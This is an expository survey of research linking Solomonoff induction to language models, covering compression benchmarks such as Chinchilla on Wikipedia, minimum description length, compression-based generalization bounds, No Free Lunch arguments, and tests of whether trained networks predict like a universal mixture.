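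A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If a file compressed with gzip grows by 2 bits when we append an "e" and by 5 bits when we append a "q", we can give "e" a weight of 1/4 and "q" a weight of 1/32. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that replacing gzip with the shortest program for each text gives Solomonoff's predictor. The match is only approximate because, as Sterkenburg notes, the length of the single shortest program and the full sum over programs can differ by more than a constant.

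Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal compressor that finds every computable pattern, but researchers did not need the theory to arrive at the training loss of language models. It led Hutter to offer a prize in 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, and that sample became a standard test file.

Delétang and colleagues used it to test Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their test data included a gigabyte each of greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

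| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

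The paper's abstract reports that Chinchilla compressed images to 43.4% and speech to 16.4% of their original size, which are better rates than those in the paper's table of results. Chinchilla beat the specialised formats on either set of figures, although its training data was mainly text. It did so through *in-context learning*, adapting to the 2,048 bytes it was given without any change to its weights. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

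The last column makes it hard to call Chinchilla a short description of Wikipedia. At two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and Alice would have to send all of it along with the compressed gigabyte. Alice and Bob could instead start from the same training script and train identical networks as the data arrive. The total message length would then be the length of the script plus the log loss accumulated along the way, and Alice would never have to send the weights. Delétang and colleagues mention this method, called prequential coding, but did not use it because Bob would have to repeat the whole training run. A trained network can therefore have a short description even if reconstructing it takes a great deal of computation, which Solomonoff's theory does not count.

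*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) takes up the same idea and reports that language models' benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress text. This gives an easy way to compare models, but it's weak evidence about Solomonoff induction, because any model with a lower log loss compresses better, regardless of its inductive bias (what makes it extend its data in one way rather than another).

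### Minimum description length

Rissanen's *minimum description length* principle, from 1978, draws more directly on Solomonoff's work. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) traces the principle's inspiration to Solomonoff's proposal to favour hypotheses with short programs.

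Say Alice must send Bob 1,000 yes-or-no labels for examples that he already has. Sending them raw costs 1,000 bits. A 100-bit rule that gives each correct label a probability of 90%, and turns out right on 900 of them, costs 100 bits for the rule and about 469 for the labels. A 600-bit rule that is always right costs 600. The cruder rule wins at 569 bits, though with 10,000 labels and the same error rate it would lose by a wide margin. In symbols, for a model $h$, inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, Alice minimises

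$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) \;-\; \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

where $\alpha$ is a prior over models that she and Bob agreed on in advance. The second term is the usual training loss. The first is a penalty for complexity, and for a neural network it's unclear what it should be. One coding scheme may be good at describing weights that repeat and another at describing weights that are mostly zero, and each will miss regularities that the other catches.

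Shaw and colleagues looked for a penalty that misses none, up to a constant. With unlimited resources, the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the network computes would be such a penalty. A real Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has a fixed number of layers and a fixed context length, so they defined a weaker target. A family of penalties for larger and larger Transformers is *asymptotically optimal* if, at each size, the shortest total description is at most a constant longer than the shortest one using programs within matching limits on time and memory. The constant must not depend on the data.

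The proof that such families exist uses a compiler called ALTA to turn an interpreter for a universal computer into Transformer weights. The program to run is a string of extra tokens at the start of the input. The interpreter's weights take a fixed number of bits to encode however large the network gets, so the rest of the total depends on the length of the program. A second theorem covers a smoother penalty that works with ordinary gradient-based training and favors weights that cluster around a few shared values.

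Both theorems are about the minimum of the objective. They don't guarantee that training will reach it, or that the constant will be small compared with any actual dataset. Shaw and colleagues tried the smoother penalty on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A Transformer with ordinary training got every training example right but only 56.4% of the test strings outside the training range, where guessing gets 50%. With the new objective and the same random start, it got 60.4% of the test strings right. When they used ALTA to set the weights by hand to a solution they knew to be simple, the network got 100% on both the training and test strings.

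The penalty came to about 870 bits for the hand-set weights and about 2.8 million for the trained ones. So the objective did rank the better solution higher, by a factor of roughly 3,000, but the optimiser failed to find it. One task with a known answer can't establish that the objective would also rank solutions correctly for language. It does illustrate that a theory could be right about which network is best and still not help to find it. Shaw and colleagues remark that none of the earlier work on universal induction had led directly to a practical training objective at scale either.

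### Guarantees from compressed size

Short descriptions have been more useful after training, for proving how well a network will do on new data. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training data, so a low training loss alone doesn't show that it will do well on new data. But there are few short descriptions, so a model that has one is unlikely to have fitted a large random sample by luck.

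Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, turned this into a guarantee for language models. Suppose the training set has $m$ documents, drawn independently, and the loss on a document always falls within a range of width $\Delta$. Fix a prior $P$ over models before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ satisfies

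$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on the training documents and $R(h)$ is the expected loss on a new one. For $P(h)$ they use what they call the Solomonoff prior, $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the model's Kolmogorov complexity given its architecture. Nobody can compute $K(h)$, but here that does no harm. Any compressed file that reproduces the model is at least about as long as the shortest program, so its size can stand in for $K(h)$ and the inequality remains true. It only gets looser.

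For example, with a million documents, an error rate between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.19 if the model compresses to 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes). The true error rate is then at most 19 percentage points above the training error. If the model compresses to ten million bits, the square root is 1.9 and the guarantee is *vacuous*, meaning no better than what random guessing achieves.

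This is why the bound gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 models in a compressible form. The starting weights come from a random seed, which takes very few bits to store, and training adjusts only a small set of numbers that determine every change to those weights.

| | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 | Random guessing |
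|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |
| Guaranteed error rate for the top guess | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |

The guarantee applies to the compressed GPT-2, which often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 writes reasonable sentences but has no useful guarantee. Shuffling the words within each training sequence made the bounds worse, as one would hope if they reflect structure in the language. Larger networks, up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better guarantees on loss than the smallest (11.95 to 12.10 bits, against 12.12).

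A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the count of documents with the much larger count of tokens. This required a different theorem, one that allows each token to depend on those before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can be useful even for very large models. LLaMA2-70B, rounded to 2 bits per weight, takes about 140 billion bits, which makes the square root about 0.2 and the penalty a few bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for guessing. The rounding happens after training, so the guarantee finally covers a model that people use and that writes good text.

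The new bound supports a weaker conclusion. It limits the average loss on fresh next tokens drawn after each passage in the sampled text, but doesn't cover passages outside the sample. Lotfi and colleagues defend it by arguing that most passages could continue in many ways, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens by memory alone. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a correlation of 97.9% with average accuracy on other tasks. They also found that as they compressed a model harder, it lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise structured patterns.

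The inequality holds for any prior chosen in advance, so its proof doesn't depend on Solomonoff's. One could define $P(h)$ from the size of the compressed file alone, without a universal computer, and get essentially the same numbers. The theorem would hold even if the file format gave the shortest codes to the most convoluted networks, though its guarantees for actual networks would probably be worthless. Solomonoff's prior is a convenient choice because it is never much worse than any computable alternative.

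### The No Free Lunch problem

Under these guarantees, a model that both fits its training data and has a short description will do well on more data of the same kind. They give no reason to expect that such a model exists for the next problem. No Free Lunch theorems formalize this limitation.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We observe that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The other 16 inputs could each go to any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. Exactly $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to 0, as most people would guess, and the same number send 0 to each of the other 18 values.

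In general, with $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible output at any unseen input. If all functions count equally, every prediction method is right on unseen inputs $1/k$ of the time on average. A method that does better than this on some functions must do worse on others.

A good record doesn't favor rules such as "the output equals the input", because the record is itself a set of observations, and the same count applies with whole problems in place of inputs. After any number of solved problems, every possible function is still equally common among the ways the series could continue. The same is true if the rules come from evolution. Suppose there were an endless population of creatures, each born with a random function from the full set, and each survived a day only if its function gave the right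 answer. After three days, all the survivors would have functions that were right about 4, 8 and 11, but only one in 19 of them would survive a new input on the fourth day.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages over the wrong problems. Nearly all functions look like noise, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The datasets people care about are highly compressible, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks also favour low complexity, even before training. If so, one kind of network can succeed across many fields without contradicting the theorem, because the problems on which it must do badly almost never come up.

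This is a plausible description of why machine learning works, because networks do succeed on many kinds of data, but it is circular as a justification. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the description but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why a preference for low complexity should be trusted next time. Citing past success doesn't answer the second question, because it again assumes that the past record is a guide to the future.

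### Simplicity from where the learner stands

Their own answer is to replace absolute simplicity with how easily a learner could get hold of a predictor, measured by the length of the shortest pointer to it. The text of *Hamlet* is long and a compressed copy is shorter, but a one-line download command is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. They call everything a learner can reach in this way its *information vantage point*.

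Formally, they give the universal computer a second input tape $q$ that holds all this background information, for instance a snapshot of the web. The predictor $M^q$ is Solomonoff's, except that every program in the mixture can read $q$. Now take any rival predictor whose complete code is $p$, and any data $x$. Write $M^{p,q}$ for the ideal predictor that can read both $p$ and $q$. Their regret theorem (regret is the extra loss compared with a rival) is

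$$\text{loss of } M^q \text{ on } x \;-\; \text{loss of the rival on } x \;\;\le\;\; \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} \;+\; c$$

with a constant $c$ that depends only on the reference computer. The logarithm is the number of bits that $M^q$ would save on this particular data if someone handed it the rival's code. The proof is short. A universal predictor that can read the rival's code can run it as one member of its mixture, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival does. The rival's lead over $M^q$ therefore can't be larger, up to a constant, than the benefit of reading the rival's code.

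A rival can beat $M^q$ only by containing information about the data that $M^q$ couldn't reach. For example, a program with next year's football results written into it will predict them better than $M^q$, but not because it reasons better. The older bound on a rival's lead depended on the rival's whole length, so it allowed a rival with a gigabyte of random numbers unrelated to the data to lead by eight billion bits. The new bound allows that rival almost no lead. A companion theorem shows that a program of $r$ bits that writes predictors, with or without randomness, can't on average put more than about $r$ bits of new information about the data into them.

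In the example with 19 numbers, the rule "output equals input" is easy to reach from almost anywhere. The cubic rule $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, taken as a remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that nobody had a practical way to single out the cubic rule before seeing those observations. This is a reason, independent of past success, to bet on the first rule. It doesn't guarantee that the bet will succeed, and they don't claim that it does. The theorem shows only that no predictor within reach would have done much better.

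### Which universal computer?

Ebtekar and colleagues list four critics of the idea that Solomonoff induction is a "gold standard": Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg. One objection they share is that description length depends on the language of description. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed piece of extra code, so the complexities that two computers assign to a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. If the two computers are chosen in advance, this constant eventually stops mattering as the string grows.

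Sterkenburg makes the reverse point that for any one string, such as an actual dataset, we can always choose a second computer on which its complexity is as different as we like. For example, if the dataset is built into the machine, a program of a few bits can print it. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that a universal prior can spread its probability over strings of any chosen length in any way, and that every prior amounts to a preference for short codes in some coding scheme. They write that "simplicity" risks being "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have."

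Herrmann made a similar argument in 2020 against learning theory's defence of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. He proved a theorem closely related to the standard one that, interpreted the same way, would support preferring complex hypotheses. This is consistent with the bounds for language models, which hold under any prior fixed in advance.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's predictor, which succeeds in the long run because it gives some weight to every rival predictor. Feeding the universal computer heavily biased random bits instead of fair coin flips yields exactly the same class of predictors, even though a program's probability then no longer halves with each extra bit. He makes this complaint about work such as Mingard, Rees and colleagues' *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which measures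 a network's bias with an ordinary compression algorithm and then relates it to Solomonoff's prior. He thinks the particular bias is the interesting finding and the reference to a universal one adds little.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior over all universal computers, rather than fixing one in advance, and updates it on a set of training sequences, much as a developer trains a language model on many documents before using it on a new one. The average extra error per sequence falls to zero as the training set grows. But Young proves that this method gives exactly the same class of predictors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Averaging over computers is equivalent to picking one, and one must still choose the weights of the average.

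The choice of vantage point similarly becomes much less arbitrary. If a learner has access to a better-suited computer, the tape $q$ contains an interpreter for it, and using it adds only the length of an address to a program. What the learner can access depends on its situation and can't be chosen for convenience. Some arbitrariness remains, because the constant $c$ still depends on the reference computer and the layout of $q$ matters as well as its contents. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the importance of layout with Borges's library of all possible books. Directions to any one book are as long as the book, so the library is useless unless a librarian has put a book such as *Hamlet* on an altar, where it is easy to find. Two learners with the same books but different ones on the altar would make different predictions, and both would be optimal under the theorem.

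So the vantage point doesn't supply the neutral notion of simplicity that the critics say is missing, and Ebtekar and colleagues don't want one. The remaining dispute is over what developers of general-purpose systems should do. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest trying to approach the regret bound, while Sterkenburg would rather developers work out which biases their systems have and where those biases fail. His earlier objection still applies, because $M^q$ is as uncomputable as the original, and two real systems with access to the same web both fall short of $M^q$ by amounts that no one can calculate.

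The theorem also ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues say in a footnote that with unlimited computation "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer", since short programs can search for good architectures. By this measure, a trained network contains little information beyond what is already in its training script and data. When computing time is limited, however, having the network is very different from having only the script, and measures of information that put a limit on computing time try to capture this difference.

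## Do trained networks predict as Solomonoff induction would?

If a network trains on many different tasks and its training succeeds completely, it ends up predicting with a weighted average over those tasks. Solomonoff's predictor is also a weighted average, but over programs. This is a better reason to expect similar predictions than the fact that Solomonoff's predictor and language models are both meant to achieve low log loss, which isn't enough on its own. Researchers have looked for the similarity in networks trained on the outputs of random programs and in language models trained only on text.

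### Training as averaging over tasks

Suppose a network is trained on 1,600 bit sequences, half consisting entirely of 1s and half generated by a fair coin, with no labels to distinguish them. All 800 sequences of the first kind begin with 111, and so do about 100 of the second. About 850 of those 900 continue with another 1, so the network minimises its log loss after 111 by giving the next 1 a probability of 850/900, or about 94%.

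Bayes' rule gives the same number. After three 1s, the odds are 8 to 1 that the sequence is the all-ones kind, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%. The network only had to match a frequency in its training data. That frequency already averages over the two sources, with more weight on the one that better fits the bits so far.

The general case works the same way. Suppose each training sequence comes from a task $\nu$, which turns up with probability $w_\nu$. The probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is then the mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$. For any predictor $\rho$,

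$$\text{expected loss of } \rho \;=\; H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the entropy of the training data, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the average number of extra bits that $\rho$ loses compared with the mixture, and it is zero only when $\rho$ makes the mixture's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it can adapt to each task only through in-context learning. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, credit this result to Pedro Ortega and others in 2019.

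The same approach gives Solomonoff induction if the training set consists of the outputs of programs written by coin flips and run on a universal computer. The resulting mixture is exactly Solomonoff's $M$. Nobody can calculate $M$, but it is easy to sample from, apart from the programs that never finish.

The universality in this recipe comes from the data. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, stress that log loss rewards matching whatever distribution the developer supplies, and does not itself weight a program of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$. By the same argument, a model trained on web text is rewarded for matching the distribution of web text. Its in-context learning is still a kind of Bayesian averaging over the sources of text, but we would need a further reason to conclude that this average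 is close to Solomonoff's.

### Networks trained on random programs

When Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this method, they had to cap the length of the programs, the number of steps and the length of the output, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and outputs can be endless. As the caps rise, the mixture approaches $M$.

The coin flips that generate programs needn't be fair, because biased ones also lead to a universal mixture. This matters in practice because most random programs do nothing of interest. In one small programming language, a better sampler raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.

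In theory, a network trained on enough of this data converges on Solomonoff's predictor. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, so they tested standard architectures in several sizes, including Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory).

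One experiment tested networks on variable-order Markov sources, for which the correct predictions are known. In these sources, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter varies with the context. An algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian average over such sources. On 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. The LSTMs also generalised to sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length. So gradient descent can find the Bayesian average, at least for a family of tasks where an efficient algorithm for it exists.

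No such yardstick exists for the outputs of programs. If a program of $\ell$ bits printed $x$, then $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-\ell}$, so the ideal predictor loses at most $\ell$ bits. It may lose far fewer, because a shorter program might also print $x$. We can therefore rank networks on this data, but we can't measure how far any network is from the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that larger networks did better, and that large Transformers trained on program outputs transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks had learned reusable, universal patterns.

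Two projects from 2026 continue this work. Tim Genewein and four co-authors, all from the 2024 team, place it within a broader account of pretrained networks as compressors. According to Li and Teng, Genewein's group named imperfect training as an important open problem for the Bayesian view. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the other project, by Aditya Cowsik and colleagues, lets the generator of random programs evolve together with the network that learns from them.

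Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that the training data alone can explain such results. By the No Free Lunch argument, a network that fits its training sequences perfectly could still do anything on a sequence outside the training data. If it does well on such sequences, part of the reason must be something about the network or the training method that was present before training.

### What untrained networks already favour

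One candidate for that reason is a bias towards simple functions. A single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates such a bias. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If the adjustable numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings.

The 27 settings are spread unevenly over the 16 possible functions of two bits. Twelve settings always output 0 and four always output 1, so a random setting gives one of the two constant functions 59% of the time. Eleven other functions get one setting each. The remaining three, including "exactly one of the inputs is 1", get none.

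Mingard and colleagues studied this bias in deep networks that learn functions of a few bits. Sterkenburg criticised their use of a compression algorithm to measure it. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, and they found that a random network's bias towards simple functions is about strong enough to cancel that growth. They could weaken the bias by choosing starting weights that made small changes in the input have chaotic effects on the output. By combining the measured bias with each function's fit to the data, they accurately predicted which functions ordinary training would find.

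Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a related result, which Ebtekar and colleagues summarise. In a wide network without loops, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings. If we draw random weights until a network fits the training data, that network will probably compute a function that a narrow one could also compute. This fits experiments in which such random searches generalise well without gradient descent.

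Both results are evidence of some bias towards simplicity. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and a short program can contain a loop that runs a billion times. A network without loops would need very many layers to do the same work, so that program's function isn't simple for the network to represent. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that narrow networks can encode small logic circuits, which brings them closer to short programs, and that Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer still. They leave open whether the bias favours all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

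### Language models on program outputs

A small, week-long experiment in 2025 reversed Grau-Moya and colleagues' test by giving the outputs of random programs to GPT-2 models trained on web text. The test set was 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s from an adapted version of the same sampler. The models read each sequence as comma-separated text. The experiment counted only the probabilities they gave to 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 100%.

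One baseline for the GPT-2 models was a Transformer trained on such sequences, though for 52,000 steps instead of the 500,000 in the original work. The others were Markov models, which had learned from another 10,000 sequences how often each bit follows the preceding few. The specially trained Transformer did best, but not by much. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the Markov models, even when these used more of the preceding bits, which hardly improved their predictions. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently beat smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight edge on long sequences.

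The Solomonoff hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, since a model trained only on text might have done very badly at this task. But the Markov models are a weak baseline. They can't detect that a sequence has started to repeat a block longer than their window, while any model of text is good at detecting repeats. The result is therefore about equally consistent with a rough version of Solomonoff induction and with an ability to copy.

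Zenil and colleagues report a larger and harsher test of 26 language models from five families, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. The models had to predict the next digit in sequences from a fixed collection of about 178,000 programs. The test compared them with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a very simple method that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 never falls more than $\log_2(1/0.10) = 3.32$ bits behind it.

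None of the 26 models stayed within that limit. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The testers chose the weight of 0.10, which Solomonoff's theory doesn't fix. A mixture that gave the counting code a weight of 1/128 could fall 7 bits behind, and one with a weight of 1/8,192 could fall 13 bits behind, so the best three models' results are consistent with some mixture. The models that kept falling behind are harder to reconcile with one, because a mixture's deficit has a ceiling. Their output format may explain part of the deficit, though, since a model that gives half its probability to words or spaces loses a bit on every digit, however well it has learned the pattern. Zenil and colleagues found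 that a model's apparent closeness to Solomonoff's weighting correlated with how much probability it put on non-digits. They conclude that neither size nor further training after the first phase had demonstrably moved the models towards a program-weighted mixture.

### The argument that language models approximate it anyway

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* argues for the resemblance with a construction, in four steps.

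1. For any text $x$, build a program that prints it. The parts are a trained language model, an arithmetic code for $x$ under that model, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed with which the model continues the text afterwards.
2. Build the model's weights into the universal computer itself, so that they no longer count towards the program's length.
3. Add up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all the seeds. The total, $\overline{M}(x)$, is at most $M(x)$, because $M$ counts these programs and all the others. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the code for $x$ and raises $\overline{M}(x)$.
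4. Divide $\overline{M}$ for the text plus one more token by $\overline{M}$ for the text alone. For long texts, the result is the model's own probability for that token, times a factor that is the same for every token and cancels out.

The paper concludes that a well-trained model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but not the conclusion. A lower bound can rise without approaching the quantity it bounds. The last step of the argument assumes that $\overline{M}$ is close to $M$ without showing that the programs left out carry little weight.

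The argument depends entirely on that assumption, because the fourth step works for any predictor. If a model always gives 50–50 odds, the division returns 50–50 odds. The paper's formulas are also evidence against the assumption. Its code uses about two bits per token more than the model's log loss, so $\overline{M}(x)$ shrinks by a factor of about four with each token relative to the probability the model gives the text. After ten tokens, it has shrunk about a millionfold. But $M(x)$ can't drop below a fixed fraction of the model's probability, because the model is one of the predictors in Solomonoff's mixture. The approximation therefore gets worse as the text gets longer, even though long texts are where the result is supposed to hold.

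The second step, building the weights into the computer, is as questionable as the first because it means choosing a computer on which this particular model is a short program. Chinchilla's weights, which come to more than a trillion bits, would no longer count towards the program's length. We should expect the model to look natural on a computer chosen that way, which is Sterkenburg's complaint about approximations whose computer nobody fixed in advance. Young adds that Solomonoff induction describes the prediction of a single sequence and has nothing that corresponds to training on a dataset, so at most it could describe a model after training.

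The paper does derive a testable prediction. If examples in a prompt help by correcting a model's errors, the most useful ones should be those that are hardest for the model. The experiment tested this with four Qwen and Llama models on three text-classification tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Examples whose correct label the model assigned the lowest probability did better than those whose correct label it assigned the highest in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. But the experiment didn't compare the hardest examples with random ones, and nearly any theory of learning would predict that a model gains little from examples it already gets right.

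The paper also attributes the benefits of scale to models approximating Solomonoff's prior more closely as they grow. If so, larger models should do better on the outputs of random programs, where that prior is the right one. But larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better.

### What a small training gap can hide

Suppose, despite these doubts, that a network has trained on a universal mix of tasks and almost reached the optimum. Li and Teng prove how large its prediction errors can still be. They define the remaining gap η as $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, the network's expected extra loss over a whole sequence, and measure the errors by the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at every step.

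A gap of 0.01 bits is tiny, since a network that lost just 0.01 bits more than the ideal on each token would have a gap of 10 bits after a thousand tokens. With a gap of 0.01 bits, the extra squared error is at most 0.007 when averaged over all tasks in proportion to their weights. But for a single task with a 20-bit program and a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the worst-case penalty is of order $0.01 \times 2^{20}$, or about 10,500. The ideal mixture's total error on the same task is at most 14.

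The proof builds a network that fails in this way. Suppose the task is one fixed, infinite sequence of bits, with an opening so distinctive that the mixture also gives it a probability of $2^{-20}$. The network copies the mixture perfectly except after this opening, where it gives 50–50 odds for each of the next 10,485 bits as long as the bits keep matching the task's sequence.

Each spoiled prediction adds at most one bit to the gap, and only one training sequence in $2^{20}$ reaches that point. The gap is therefore at most $10{,}485 / 2^{20}$, just under 0.01 bits. On the task itself, though, the network guesses blindly 10,485 times, with a squared error of 1/2 each time, for a total of more than 5,200. Because the task is so rare, this adds only about 0.005 to the average. Li and Teng show that infinitely many tasks allow a failure of this order.

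Twenty bits is less than three bytes, and each additional bit doubles the penalty. For a task with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about $10^{299}$, which is too large to guarantee anything. Solomonoff induction's most attractive property is that it learns every computable pattern, with an amount of extra error that depends on the pattern's complexity. A network with a very small gap keeps that property for common tasks but may lose it for nearly all others.

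In practice, we can infer little about performance on any one rare task from a low average loss or a good average benchmark score. The theorem doesn't show that real networks fail this way, because its proof uses a network deliberately constructed to have all its error in one place. Gradient descent may distribute errors in a less harmful way or a more harmful one, and we can't determine which from the gap alone.

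What protects a task is its share of the training mix. Li and Teng prove a bound for any family of tasks with a total share $1/C$. On average over the family, the network's squared error exceeds that of a predictor built for the family alone by at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\,\right)^2$$

| Family's share of training | Most extra error with no gap | Most extra error with a gap of 0.01 bits |
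|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 28 |
| One task with a share of $2^{-20}$ | 14 | 7,900 |

A gap that hardly matters when a family of tasks makes up 10% of the data can dominate the bound when the family makes up one part in a million. The bound depends on the family's total share, not on how rare each task within it is, so a thousand rare but related tasks can together keep the bound low. Developers often add real or synthetic examples of an important but scarce kind of task, and mix in some of the old data so that the model doesn't forget it. The formula gives a reason for this practice. If the new tasks make up 10% of the mix and the gap stays at 0.01 bits, the bound is 3.2 for them and about 0.2 for the original 90%.

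Li and Teng also suggest training the network to minimise the square of a sequence's total log loss. Sequences it predicts badly then count for much more, and the worst-case penalty grows with the square root of $\eta/w$. The gap is then in different units, so the figures above don't carry over directly. All these results are for sequences of the same length as those in training, and Li and Teng leave longer ones as an open problem.

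### Telling an approximation from a good predictor

A network might predict the outputs of programs well because it weighs programs by length, or because it has learned to count, copy and spot repeats. Most tests so far can't distinguish between these explanations. Zenil and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, good compression is weak evidence. They propose comparing sequences that are statistically similar but come from programs of different complexity.

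One such sequence starts with any seven bits that aren't all 0, and each later bit is 1 if exactly one of the bits six and seven places back is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sequence repeats every 127 bits, and in each cycle every pattern of six bits except 000000 comes once before a 0 and once before a 1. A predictor that looks only at the last six bits will therefore do hardly better than it would on coin flips. But the rule fits in a line of code, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon get nearly every bit right, and so should a good approximation to it.

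In a small experiment of this kind, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences, generated by rules from a list of 11,250, and scored them on the next 64 bits. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits and context tree weighting both got 54% right, but context tree weighting had a much lower log loss on the next bit (0.81 against 6.89). A mixture over the listed rules got 65% when it weighted them by program length and 75% when it weighted all compatible rules equally.

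The mixtures had a large advantage because the right rule was on their list. Weighting the rules by length did worse than weighting them equally. The 48 rules were selected evenly from four families, not sampled in proportion to the weights, so there was no particular reason to expect Solomonoff's weighting to do best. A predictor can therefore do better on such a test by being less like Solomonoff's.

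This suggests testing the odds a network gives, not only its success rate. Suppose a 12-bit and a 15-bit program both fit the data so far and disagree about the next bit. If no other programs matter, Solomonoff's predictor favours the shorter one by 8 to 1. A network that favours it by 2 to 1, or by 1,000 to 1, may predict very well, but it isn't predicting as Solomonoff induction would. Testers would have to choose the universal computer first, because program lengths depend on it. Li and Teng show that if program lengths on two computers differ by up to $c$ bits, a gap measured on one can count up to $4^c$ times as much on the other. For $c = 20$ that is about a trillion, so a network could be an excellent approximation on one computer and have no useful guarantee on the other.

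We can also test a network by counting its mistakes on the outputs of many programs. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor, because the predictor gave the true value a probability of 1/2 or less. Its total loss on the output of an $N$-bit program is at most about $N$ bits, so it makes at most about $N$ mistakes. If the network approximates this predictor, its mistakes should rise with the length of the shortest program for each sequence. If it relies on patterns it learned from its training text, its mistakes should depend more on how common the sequence's pattern was in that text.

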